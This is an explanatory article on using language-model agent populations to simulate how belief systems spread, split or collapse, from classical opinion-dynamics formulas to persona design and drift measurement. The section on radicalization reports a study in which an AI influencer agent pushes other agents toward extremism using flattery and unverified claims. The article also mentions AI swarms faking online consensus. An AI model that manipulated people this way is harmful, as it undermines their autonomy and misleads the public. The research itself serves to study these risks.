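# Simulating how belief systems change with populations of language-model agents

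## From equations of social influence to language-model agents

A belief system, such as a religion or political ideology, is a set of connected beliefs in which changing one puts pressure on the others. Historians can usually describe how a given belief system kept its followers for centuries or lost them within a decade, but nobody can rerun a society with one detail changed to learn which detail mattered. Researchers have therefore built artificial populations, in mathematics from the 1950s and later in computer code, to study how opinions change when people influence one another. In the 2020s, many began to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the members of these populations. The researcher gives each member a worldview, lets the members exchange messages, and records which beliefs spread, which split the group into camps and which disappear. Researchers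 want to know whether such a population can show how belief systems compete, stabilize or collapse.

How a simulated population's beliefs change depends largely on what happens inside each member when it receives a message. In older models, researchers wrote a formula for this step, while in newer ones a language model carries it out without an explicit formula. The formulas are still the easiest way to see what changed, and researchers still use them to describe what language models do in groups.

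### Agent-based models

An agent-based model is a simulation in which group patterns arise from many individuals following local rules. The best-known example is the segregation model that the economist Thomas Schelling published around 1970. Schelling gave households of two kinds a mild preference, such as wanting at least 30% of their neighbors to be of their own kind, and let the dissatisfied ones move. The neighborhoods separated sharply, although no household wanted that. Segregation isn't part of the rule for any one household, so the only way to find the pattern is to work out what happens when every household follows the rule.

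Opinion dynamics is the study of how stances change in a group as its members influence one another. A stance is an agent's position on one question, usually recorded as a number, for instance on a scale from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance). The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists other formats, from a plain yes or no to the five-point and eleven-point scales of opinion surveys. Besides the starting stances, a model needs a network (who can hear whom), a schedule (who speaks when) and an update rule, which determines an agent's next stance from its current stance and the stances it hears.

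### Three classical update rules

The simplest rule is averaging. DeGroot (1974) used it to describe how a group such as a panel of experts could pool its members' estimates until they agree. Write xᵢ(t) for the stance of agent i in round t, and wᵢⱼ for the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1. Then

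xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Suppose two agents start with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. In each round, the first agent gives three quarters of the weight to its own opinion and one quarter to the other's, while the second weighs both equally. After one round their opinions are 0.35 and 0.5, and if they keep averaging this way, they converge to 0.4. This is closer to the first agent's starting opinion because the agent that gives less weight to the other has more influence on the result.

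Averaging easily produces agreement. Hegselmann and Krause state in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002) that a group approaches consensus from any starting point if every two agents both give some weight to a third. Lasting disagreement requires closed circles, such as two pairs of agents who listen only to their own partners. The psychologist Robert Abelson, whom Hegselmann and Krause quote, was already wondering in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get the two opposed camps that studies of divided communities kept finding.

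Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen offered one answer in 1990. In their rule every agent remains attached to the stance it started with:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − aᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The number aᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly an agent is attached to its starting stance. An agent with a value of 0 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with a value of 1 never moves. The starting stance acts as an anchor, pulling the agent back whatever its neighbors say. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce an example with four agents who begin at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third has an attachment of 1, the others have attachments between roughly 0.2 and 0.3, and every agent except the third gives some weight to all four. They settle at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. With the same weights and no anchors, all four would end at 75, because the third agent listens only to itself. Fairly weak anchors can therefore keep a group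 permanently divided, even if its members keep talking.

The other well-known answer is bounded confidence: agents take account only of stances that lie close enough to their own. Hegselmann and Krause analyzed the version in which everybody updates at once. Each agent looks at all stances within a tolerance ε of its own, its own included, and moves to their plain average:

xᵢ(t+1) = the mean of all xⱼ(t) for which |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

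Suppose four agents hold the stances 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the tolerance is 0.25. The agent at 0.1 averages its stance with 0.3 and moves to 0.2. The agent at 0.3 averages its stance with 0.1 and 0.5 and stays at 0.3. The agent at 0.5 averages its stance with 0.3 and moves to 0.4. The agent at 0.9 has no other agent within its tolerance, so it stays at 0.9. In the next round the first three all move to 0.3, and after that nothing changes.

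| Tolerance | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 | 0.4375 for all four |

With a tolerance of 0.45, the agent at 0.5 takes every agent's stance into account, including the one at 0.9, and pulls that agent toward the others. All four meet at 0.4375. The outcome changes from two groups to one at a tolerance of exactly 0.4, the widest gap between neighboring stances at the start. Hegselmann and Krause proved that a group of up to four agents reaches consensus if and only if no initial gap between neighbors exceeds the tolerance. With five agents, this condition no longer guarantees consensus, because a gap wider than the tolerance can open as the agents change their stances.

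Larger groups show how this happens. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 agents at random stances between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, 38 separate opinions survived; with 0.15, the agents ended in two camps; with 0.25, they agreed. (The four agents in the table fail to agree at 0.25 only because none of them has a stance between 0.5 and 0.9 to link the two sides.) At middling tolerances, the split starts at the edges. The most extreme agents have neighbors on only one side, so they drift inward and form clusters. Each cluster then attracts agents from the thinner regions next to it, including some from nearer the center, until the center empties. Once the gap between the two halves exceeds the tolerance, they no longer influence each other, and under this rule the split is permanent.

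Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), studied the same idea with a different schedule. Two agents meet at random, and if their stances x and x′ differ by less than the threshold, each moves part of the way toward the other, so x becomes x + μ(x′ − x) and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′), where μ is at most 0.5. Here too, high thresholds bring the group together and low ones leave several clusters. But the schedule also affects the number of clusters. Suppose the four agents from the table have a threshold of 0.25 and each pair that meets within it settles halfway (μ = 0.5). If 0.3 and 0.5 meet first, they settle at 0.4, which leaves the agent at 0.1 outside the threshold. If 0.1 and 0.3 meet first, they settle at 0.2, which leaves the agent at 0.5 outside it. Either way the group ends in three clusters, whereas the simultaneous version gave two with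 the same starting stances and threshold.

These rules explain lasting disagreement differently. Under DeGroot's rule, people keep disagreeing because opposing groups don't listen to each other. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's, they listen but are pulled back toward their initial opinions. Under bounded confidence, they have stopped listening because their opinions are too far apart. New contacts between the groups would therefore end the disagreement under DeGroot's rule but have no effect under bounded confidence.

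### What the formulas leave out

In all of these models, an agent receives and produces only numbers, whereas people receive sermons, jokes and statistics. Starnini and colleagues note that traditional models have mostly left out opinions expressed as text. This omission matters because people can hold the same position for different reasons. For example, two people might both score 0.7 on support for legalizing drugs, one because prohibition fills the prisons and the other because adults should decide what they put in their own bodies. News that the prisons are emptying ought to change the first person's opinion but not the second's, yet the models predict the same future for both because they record only the score.

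Some modelers did add arguments to their agents, as items on a list of pros and cons or as nodes in a network. Betz (2021), in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, points out that the modeler then has to decide in advance how reasons combine, for instance whether their strengths add up or whether a case is only as strong as its weakest reason. Philosophers disagree about this, so every formal model of argument rests on a disputed assumption. The agents also work from a fixed stock of arguments. They can pass these on or drop them, but they cannot invent, rephrase or merge arguments.

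These models also lack links between beliefs. A model can give each agent a stance on each of several topics, but the stances change independently unless the modeler connects them. *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III* (Riegler and Douven, 2009) is an exception. Its agents hold many logically connected beliefs and search for a whole theory, meaning a set of sentences in a given language, whereas agents in earlier models estimated a single number. Such a theory is much closer to a belief system. The approach depends on the modelers supplying the language and the logic, which is feasible for a small formal language but hard to imagine for a belief system such as Calvinism.

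### What a language-model agent puts in their place

A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word, and it can continue almost any text it is given. Here, a language-model agent is a language model with a role, a memory and the ability to send and receive messages. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the prompt (the text that the model is to continue) and processes the answer. It also keeps track of the agent's state, because the model itself retains nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a human user from agents that interact with one another, either to get a task done or to simulate human behavior. Simulations of belief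 change use the second kind.

One update goes roughly as follows. The harness picks a speaker and a listener according to the researcher's chosen network and schedule. It builds a prompt from the listener's persona (the text describing who the agent is and what it believes), some record of earlier exchanges, the speaker's message and an instruction to respond. The model replies, and the harness extracts a stance from the reply, or prompts the model for one separately, and stores it for the next round. The network and schedule are the same kind as in the classical models, and only the steps from prompt to stance, which replace the formula, are new.

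*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) prints the prompts it uses in place of an equation. The listener, called the Discussant, is given an opinion on the conclusion of a piece of reasoning and must decide whether to keep it after hearing an Opponent's argument. It has to answer in a set form, with ACCEPT, REJECT or IGNORE and a reason after "because". The Opponent is asked for personal arguments that nobody has used yet. If the Discussant rejects the argument, the Opponent states whether it now accepts, rejects or ignores the Discussant's stance. Otherwise the conversation ends.

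This setup has no explicit weight, attachment or tolerance. Whether an argument changes an agent's opinion depends on the model's parameters, which are set by training and which nobody can read off as a rule. It also depends on the wording of the prompt, which can have effects its writer doesn't control. In the Discussant's instructions, IGNORE means setting aside one's own original opinion, but in the reply form a few lines later, the agent writes that it ignores "your stance", meaning the Opponent's, which is nearly the opposite. A language model still produces a fluent answer despite this defect, and the harness counts it, whereas an equation with a similar defect would not run.

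Researchers gain an agent that can take in an argument, answer it and come up with another. They also gain, in some form, the links between beliefs, since the model is trained on human writing, which contains the usual connections between, say, views on prisons and views on drugs. Betz hoped that this would make such simulations neutral between rival theories of argument, because the modeler no longer has to choose one. That seems too generous, because the choice is still made through the training data and training method, where it is harder to inspect. Starnini and colleagues write that a gain in realism has to outweigh the lack of interpretability. Researchers can recover some interpretability by fitting equations to the agents' recorded stances, but such an equation summarizes behavior and does not reveal the rule that produced it.

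Betz's own simulation is dated, but it already had most of the appeal and pitfalls of these studies. It ran on GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than any a researcher would choose today. Twenty agents discussed drug legalization for 150 rounds, drawing at first on 660 short posts from the debating site Kialo. Each agent could hold eight posts at a time, and these determined its stance. Betz computed the stance from perplexity, a measure of how improbable claims for and against legalization were, under the model, as continuations of the agent's posts. The stance was the perplexity of the claims against legalization divided by the sum of the two perplexities. For example, if the claims against had a perplexity of 30 and the claims in favor had a perplexity of 20, the agent's stance was 0.6, which leans toward legalization.

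In this design Betz still wrote by hand the rules for which posts an agent picked up from the others. Agents chose posts at random, from agents with similar stances (homophily), or with a preference for posts that confirmed their view. The language model did the reading and writing. Betz ran 150 conversations for each of twelve combinations of rule and agent type. When the agents only passed existing posts around, the results resembled those of the formal models. With random selection, 6% of the agents ended up in a cluster of like-minded agents. With homophily, more than 70% did, and in some conversations the agents split into two groups.

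Betz then let the agents write their own posts, and the rules for picking up posts made almost no difference. The outcome depended mainly on two settings that control how far the model strays from the most probable next word. More than 70% of the conversations ended in full consensus when the settings kept the model close to that word, compared with fewer than 2% when they let it stray further, whichever rule governed picking up posts. One agent shows how writing could have this effect. It talked itself out of its position, which an agent in the classical formulas cannot do. It began firmly in favor of legalization, at 0.8, and at round 17 it stood at 0.64, with six posts in favor and none clearly against. It then wrote a post predicting that legal drugs would lead to personal vendettas and violent crime. The post went into its own memory, others like it followed, and two rounds later the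 agent stood at 0.49.

Cautious sampling may itself produce agreement, but part of the consensus in Betz's simulation may have come from the prompt. The text before every new post included the sentence "I more or less agree with what my peers are saying here," and cautiously sampled posts would follow that statement more closely than adventurously sampled ones. The simulation also covered only one topic, and Betz listed both the prompts and the topic among the things later work should vary.

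### Three targets and three strengths of claim

Whether a flaw like this is serious depends on what the simulation is meant to provide evidence about. If researchers use the agents as stand-ins to learn about people, the hidden update has to resemble the human one in the respects that matter, and only data from people can establish that it does. Agent-based models have been short of such data since long before language models arrived.

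Other researchers want to learn about populations of AI agents, because such agents increasingly interact with one another directly. Starnini and colleagues treat this as a subject in its own right and cite experiments in which groups of language models tended toward consensus without any incentive to agree, although large groups reached it only when the models were capable enough. Because the agents are themselves the subject of study, researchers don't need to show that they resemble humans, only that the experiment's models, prompts and message channels resemble those of agents in actual use. A quirk of wording that would spoil a study of people may be something a study of AI agents should record.

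The remaining target is a mixed population of people and AI, such as a forum where only some accounts are human, or a public that discusses politics with chatbots. Starnini and colleagues mention language models that weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and the danger that swarms of AI accounts could fake a consensus online. Evidence for such cases has to include people responding to AI and AI responding to people. Even a perfect simulation of human debate or a perfect record of AI agents interacting with each other would not provide it.

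Claims also differ in strength. The weakest is that something could happen, and one well-understood run can be enough to support it. Schelling's model showed that sharp segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it did not establish what had segregated Chicago, where prejudice may well have been strong. With language-model agents, even this weak claim must specify whether it is about AI agents or people. If a group of agents splits into camps, the run shows that AI agents can do so under those conditions, but it at best suggests that people could.

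A stronger claim is that the simulation shows why something happens. To support this claim, the mechanism in the model has to correspond to one in the world, and the researcher has to rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same results. Starnini and colleagues describe how easily two mechanisms can do so. Suppose stances run from −1 to 1, and an agent at −0.5 hears a message at −0.2 and moves to −0.6. The agent may have recoiled from a stance less negative than its own, or it may have taken any negative message as another reason to be negative. A positive message would distinguish the two mechanisms, because an agent that recoils would become more negative, while one that follows the direction of the message would become less so. In a classical model, the researcher at least knows which mechanism is in the code, but with language-model agents the researcher has to find out by experiment.

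The strongest claim a simulation can support is that something will happen. To support it, the simulation must forecast, more than once and with useful accuracy, results that the researcher did not have when making the forecast. Matching data the researcher already had is much weaker evidence, because a researcher can always adjust a model until it fits. With language models, unlike equations, the outcome must also be missing from the model's training text. An agent population that reproduces the course of the Reformation may only be repeating historical accounts from that text.

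## Giving agents a worldview

Researchers who simulate rival doctrines usually write each agent's doctrine into its prompt, as a single sentence, a page of biography or a map of linked beliefs. Some retrain the model instead. Whether a method is good enough depends on what a doctrine consists of, a question political scientists took up long before language models existed.

### What makes beliefs a system

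Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called whatever binds the beliefs in a system together "constraint", and he used the word in two senses. Static constraint is how well one known attitude predicts a person's others. For example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the public pension program, probably also opposes nationalizing industries and steeply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one belief will make the person adjust others. A single survey can measure static constraint from correlations between answers, but to measure dynamic constraint, a researcher has to change someone's mind about one thing and see which other beliefs change.

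Beliefs also differ in how central they are. Converse imagined a person who favors a policy and supports a party that also favors it. If the party then turns against the policy, the person can give up either the party or the policy, and the one they keep is more central.

In Converse's view, logic supplies little of this constraint. It rules out wanting higher spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget all at once. But it can't explain why the Shakers, who withdrew from the wider world much as the Amish did, prized new machinery. Most people receive their beliefs in packages that a tiny minority put together, and they often learn which beliefs go together without learning why. Converse expected most Americans of his day to know that communists were atheists, but few to be able to explain the connection.

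A language model picks up many of these packages of beliefs from its training text. Researchers have to test separately whether it will also revise one belief when another changes.

A single stance can't represent an ideology, because an ideology constrains which beliefs go together. A libertarian and a religious conservative might both score 0.1 on raising taxes but disagree completely about drugs, and a simulation that records only taxes would put them in the same camp. It also couldn't show believers giving up a minor belief to protect a central one, which is one of the main ways doctrines survive.

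### Labels and demographic personas

The simplest way to give an agent a worldview is to write one line, such as "you oppose gun control" or "you are a socialist." The researcher knows exactly what each agent received and can change one word at a time. But the model fills in the rest, and may not do so as the researcher expects.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test while impersonating invented people. Each model played the same 200,000 personas, which were short descriptions of roles, backgrounds and interests, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. The test places a respondent on a map with an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Every model's answers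 fell mainly in the left-libertarian quarter. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters covered between 14% and 35% of the map, and those with 70 billion or more covered between 37% and 49%. A researcher who needs authoritarian agents therefore can't rely on varied biographies to produce them.

Bernardelle and colleagues then added an explicit label to every persona. "Right-authoritarian" moved all seven models in the intended direction. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, moved 4.7 points right and 7.2 points toward authoritarianism, on axes that run from −10 to 10. "Left-libertarian" worked as intended on the large models, but three of the four small ones moved right on economics, Qwen2.5-7B by 2.8 points, possibly because "libertarian" suggests free markets in American usage. A label may therefore produce a different ideology from the one it names, so researchers should check their agents' views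 with a questionnaire before the first exchange.

A demographic persona lists attributes such as age, gender, education and region. Researchers can use census data to create a whole population of these personas in the right proportions, but demographics are a poor guide to what a particular person believes. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) measured how poor a guide they are, using language models that are now several generations old.

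Chuang and colleagues used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements, on topics from gun control to talking with the dead, between −3 (certainly false) and +3 (certainly true). An earlier factor analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups by finding which ratings rose and fell together, and these groups served as the belief network. The researchers built a language-model twin of each respondent and measured how far the twin's ratings were from the person's own. Some twins received only demographics. Others also received the person's rating of one statement, either from the same group as the test questions or from a different one.

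| Average error | No information | Demographics | Demographics and a belief from another group | Demographics and a belief from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.68 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.46 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.05 | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

Demographics alone helped two models slightly and made the other two slightly worse. One related belief helped all four, while an unrelated belief helped little or not at all beyond demographics. The models had evidently learned some static constraint from human writing, but the gains varied by topic. ChatGPT's error on supernatural beliefs fell from 2.58 with demographics alone to 1.26 with a related belief. On partisan political issues, the relevant topic for simulating political ideologies, it fell only from 1.41 to 1.34.

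### Profiles from surveys

If beliefs predict beliefs better than demographics do, the obvious next step is to put more of them in the prompt. Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *BeliefSim*, did this to predict who would believe which news claims. They took 126 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and sorted them into seven dimensions:

- worldview and identity
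- trust in sources of knowledge
- style of thinking
- conspiracy mentality
- morals and values
- emotion
- mental shortcuts

The prompt gave the agent a demographic group, that group's most common answer to each selected question, and an instruction to stay consistent with these beliefs "where reasonable."

Borah and colleagues compared the agents' predictions with the judgments of real participants. On a set of rumors, average accuracy across models rose from 56.8% with no information to 65.6% with demographics and survey beliefs. On a standard misinformation test, it rose from 88.9% to 90.9%. Demographics alone lowered accuracy on both. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Borah and colleagues reported the belief dimension that scored best in each case. Surprisingly, agents were more accurate when given one dimension at a time than when given all seven together.

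They also tested for stereotyping by swapping the demographic label, for instance from male to female, on claims that people in both groups had judged alike. An agent that changes its answer is relying on the label alone. The Llama and DeepSeek models changed their answers often, while Mistral and Qwen did so less.

Building a profile from each question's most common answer can also produce a combination of beliefs that nobody holds. Suppose three people answer three yes-or-no questions, and each says no to a different one. The most common answer to every question is yes, but no one said yes to all three. The procedure can therefore lose the pattern across answers that makes the beliefs a system.

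Basing each profile on one real survey respondent ensures that at least one person had that combination of traits. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, built 3,309 agents this way from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Each profile covers about two dozen attributes, including work, family, religion, party and trust in other people. *Synthia*, a persona generator from 2025, starts from social media posts instead and keeps the links between the people who wrote them, which also gives the researcher a realistic network.

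Even a good profile is incomplete, and the model fills the gaps with whatever is typical. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that synthetic respondents follow a few key cues and are only weakly aligned with the individuals they are based on. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that adding detail cannot solve the problem, because a profile is fixed while people behave differently from one situation to the next.

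### Linked beliefs and fine-tuning

Another approach records the links between beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework called GenMinds, in which a language model interviews a person with questions such as "why do you support X?" and converts the answers into a graph. Each node is a concept, and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, with a sign and a level of confidence. In the paper's example, a person says that transparency about how surveillance footage is used would ease privacy concerns and help to reduce crime. When the researcher sets transparency to "high", the probability of privacy concern falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposition to surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

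This approach is appealing because a researcher can see why the agent changed its mind. Li and colleagues argue that agents with only a persona tend to produce reasons after the fact, and that a group of them can agree on a bland compromise that no member reasoned its way to. They acknowledge that people are inconsistent too, but argue that human contradictions have a history and a structure, which a simulation should reproduce. However, GenMinds is a proposal, and the surveillance figures illustrate the method without testing it. Its graphs also allow no loops, so they cannot represent two beliefs that support each other, such as trust in a prophet and trust in the scripture that supports his authority.

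A graph still has to be paired with a language model that reads and writes messages. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), one component reads each incoming message and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the message supports one side of a question. A fixed rule of probability then uses that number to update the belief, and the language model can't change the belief any other way. This restores the explicit update rule of the classical models and leaves the language model only to interpret messages and express the agent's beliefs. The experiments used a single concept, so they don't yet show how a change spreads through a network of concepts.

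Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen text, here a group's own writing. This stores the worldview in the model's parameters. The agent can pick up vocabulary, favorite arguments and assumptions that nobody would think to put in a persona, and because these aren't stored in the prompt, a long conversation can't push them out. However, Li and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires a lot of computing power and large, high-quality datasets. The researcher also can't easily check which beliefs the training instilled. Converse's argument suggests that a model trained on sermons and manifestos may produce only agents that believe as the writers do, because the people who write a movement's texts hold its doctrine far more tightly than its followers do.

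Chuang and colleagues trained on survey answers instead, which represent ordinary believers but don't preserve their language. With any training material, it helps to choose an agent's label independently of its training. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), an agent with medical fine-tuning can be labeled a "mathematician", so the researchers can separate the effect of what an agent knows from the effect of what others take it to be. The same design would work for an agent trained on Catholic texts and introduced to its neighbors as a Marxist.

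### One agent written in two forms

Of the two people in the previous section who scored 0.7 on legalizing drugs, one was worried about full prisons. Here she is as a profile in the style of a survey respondent, with the stance added at the end:

> Your name is Ellen Marsh. You are 61 and live with your husband in a small town in Ohio. You have two grown children. You finished high school and work full time as a bookkeeper. Your family's income is about average. You are Protestant and go to church most Sundays. You call yourself slightly conservative but belong to no party. You think drugs should probably be legal, because drug laws fill the prisons.

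The table below represents her as a small network of beliefs. The numbers are invented probabilities that she affirms each statement. The last column shows how they change when she learns that the prisons are emptying even though the drug laws have not changed.

| Belief | Depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drug laws fill the prisons | Evidence | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B. Drug laws do more harm than good | 0.8 if A holds, 0.3 if not | 0.75 | 0.35 |
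| C. Drugs should be legal | 0.9 if B holds, 0.1 if not | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| D. Courts should free people jailed for possession | 0.9 if B holds, 0.3 if not | 0.75 | 0.51 |

Each probability is calculated from the ones above it. Before the news, the probability of B is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Afterward it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, and the probabilities of C and D fall as a result. The other supporter of legalization would have a belief about personal freedom in place of A and B, so that person's probability would stay at 0.7 after the same news.

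With the profile, we can't predict how the news will affect Ellen's beliefs. The model may update them as the network would, or it may portray her as never having been very keen on legal drugs because she is a slightly conservative churchgoer. The network makes a definite prediction, but it represents only four statements. If a neighbor argues that addiction destroys families, the argument can't affect the network until somebody adds a node for it. A sensible compromise is to use the network to determine what Ellen believes and the profile to determine how she talks.

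### Does pushing one belief move related ones?

Whatever form the worldview takes, the researcher should check that it behaves like a system. Seckin and colleagues checked this while studying whether one AI agent can radicalize another. Their target agents, running on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, played the 3,309 survey profiles. An influencer agent chatted with each target until it found a belief important to the target, such as "Retirement enhances quality of life." The target then named a related belief it held. It was also given a list of ten trivial statements, such as the claim that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, and picked the one that resonated with it least.

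In the resonance condition, the influencer pushed the target to become more extreme about the important belief. In the persuasion condition, it pushed the unimportant one. Each conversation lasted 30 turns. Every five turns, the target answered questions on six measures, outside the conversation so that the answers would not affect it:

- how important the belief was
- how much warmer it felt toward supporters than opponents
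- how much money it would give each month
- how many hours a week it would spend on the belief
- whether it would join a protest that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war for the belief

In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

Both kinds of pressure made the targets more extreme on all six measures, although the effect of persuasion on violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns. To compare the two, Seckin and colleagues subtracted each condition's control and then took the difference:

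Δ = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

For instance, if resonance raised the importance rating by 1.0 over its control and persuasion raised it by 0.6, Δ would be 0.4. Δ was positive on every measure and grew over the conversation. The same pattern appeared with another small model, Qwen3-8B. The influencers tried seven specific tactics, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims, but none worked best on all measures.

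In the comparison between resonance and persuasion, the beliefs differed in subject as well as importance, so some of the advantage of resonance may come from what the beliefs were about. For example, it is easier to imagine giving money or time to a cause connected with retirement than to one about the superiority of mountains.

When the influencer pushed the important belief, the related belief also became more extreme, while the unimportant one stayed comparatively low and stable. Seckin and colleagues take this spillover as a sign of connected belief structures within the agents. It is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the agents gave higher numbers to every question as the conversation went on. But the related beliefs were often close to paraphrases of the target beliefs, so thirty turns of arguing for one also made the case for the other. For example, one target belief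 was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness.

Coppock and Green (2020) explain in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* that if a message about one issue changes only the attitude to that issue, the change has not spread through the belief system. If two attitudes change, the change may have spread from one to the other, or the message may have acted on both directly. In their survey experiments on people, changing one attitude usually moved related ones little or not at all, even among political elites whose opinions were highly consistent. An agent whose beliefs all move together may therefore be more systematic than the person it represents, which can be checked against human data.

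A stricter test would use a message that bears on only one belief, like the news about the prisons, and then ask about a belief that depends on it, such as freeing people jailed for possession. It would also track an unrelated belief that matters just as much to the agent, instead of a trivial one. With a network agent, the researcher can work out the expected change beforehand and check the agent's answers against it.

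### Does the worldview survive long use?

An agent in a simulation may read hundreds of messages, and each becomes part of the context for its next answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how this buildup affects the beliefs of models without a persona. They asked a model the same question before and after it debated, was exposed to persuasion, read or did research.

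The debate and persuasion tasks used moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, in conversations of up to ten rounds. The reading and research tasks used questions from political surveys, and the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. Geng and colleagues did not run Gemini or Grok on debate or persuasion.

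| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The figures for debate and persuasion probably overstate how easily a typical belief changes, because the safety requests were ones the two models already disagreed on. All the figures also include answers that would have changed anyway if the model had simply been asked again. Still, the differences between models are large enough to matter to anyone choosing one for a simulation. GPT-5 changed its answers far more than Claude under persuasion but less after reading, so the models can't be given a single ranking for how easily they change their answers.

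The models' actions also changed, but not by the same amount as their stated beliefs. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which each available action implied a stance, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism. After debate, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its actions and 54.7% of its stated beliefs, while Claude changed 40.0% of its actions and only 24.9% of its stated beliefs. Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the early rounds and then leveled off, whereas actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Researchers who record only stated beliefs could therefore conclude too early that agents have stopped changing.

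A study of belief change needs agents that respond to arguments, so some change is desirable. The cause of the changes is more worrying. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in the reading material that were most relevant to the survey questions, the shifts did not consistently shrink. In one analysis of selected texts and topics, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative books with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. The general slant of the text was apparently enough to change its answers. In a simulation, an agent might likewise convert because most of the messages it recently received came from one side, even if none of them contained an argument about the question.

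These experiments tested the models' own opinions, and an assigned worldview could be more or less stable. Chuang and colleagues mention earlier agents that started out believing global warming was a hoax but soon returned to the scientific consensus. This suggests that a worldview is especially unstable when it conflicts with the model's training. Researchers can check for such drift by giving each agent a long, unrelated conversation and then repeating the opening questionnaire.

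Researchers can also build in resistance to change. *ScioMind* (2026) gives its agents an explicit anchor, much like the attachment to a starting stance in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, and profiles that change with experience. This makes the agents more stable, but researchers studying doctrines can't count the survival of a faith as a finding if the code holds agents to it.

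## Running the exchanges and measuring change

Once the agents have worldviews, the harness (the code around the model) runs a short loop that passes messages between them and records how their stances change. Some seemingly routine steps in this loop can unite or divide a group almost regardless of what the agents believe, so readers need to know how the researchers set them.

### The simulation loop

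Much of the usual loop comes from Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* had ten agents write and read tweets. In outline, the code does the following:

1. Give each agent a persona, a starting stance and a memory, and decide who can hear whom.
2. Choose a speaker and one or more listeners.
3. Prompt the speaker's model for a message.
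4. Put the message into each listener's prompt.
5. Prompt each listener's model for its new opinion.
6. Convert that opinion to a number and store it.
7. Add the exchange to the agents' memories.
8. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

Researchers can assign the agents' starting stances or let the agents choose them. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) first let the agents choose, giving them personas with an age, a job and a writing style but no political attributes. Every agent hedged and every opening opinion scored exactly 0, so there was no disagreement at the start and no opinion to spread. Nasim and Fay therefore gave each agent an attitude in words, such as "you are sceptical of this claim", and had it write an opening opinion in its own voice.

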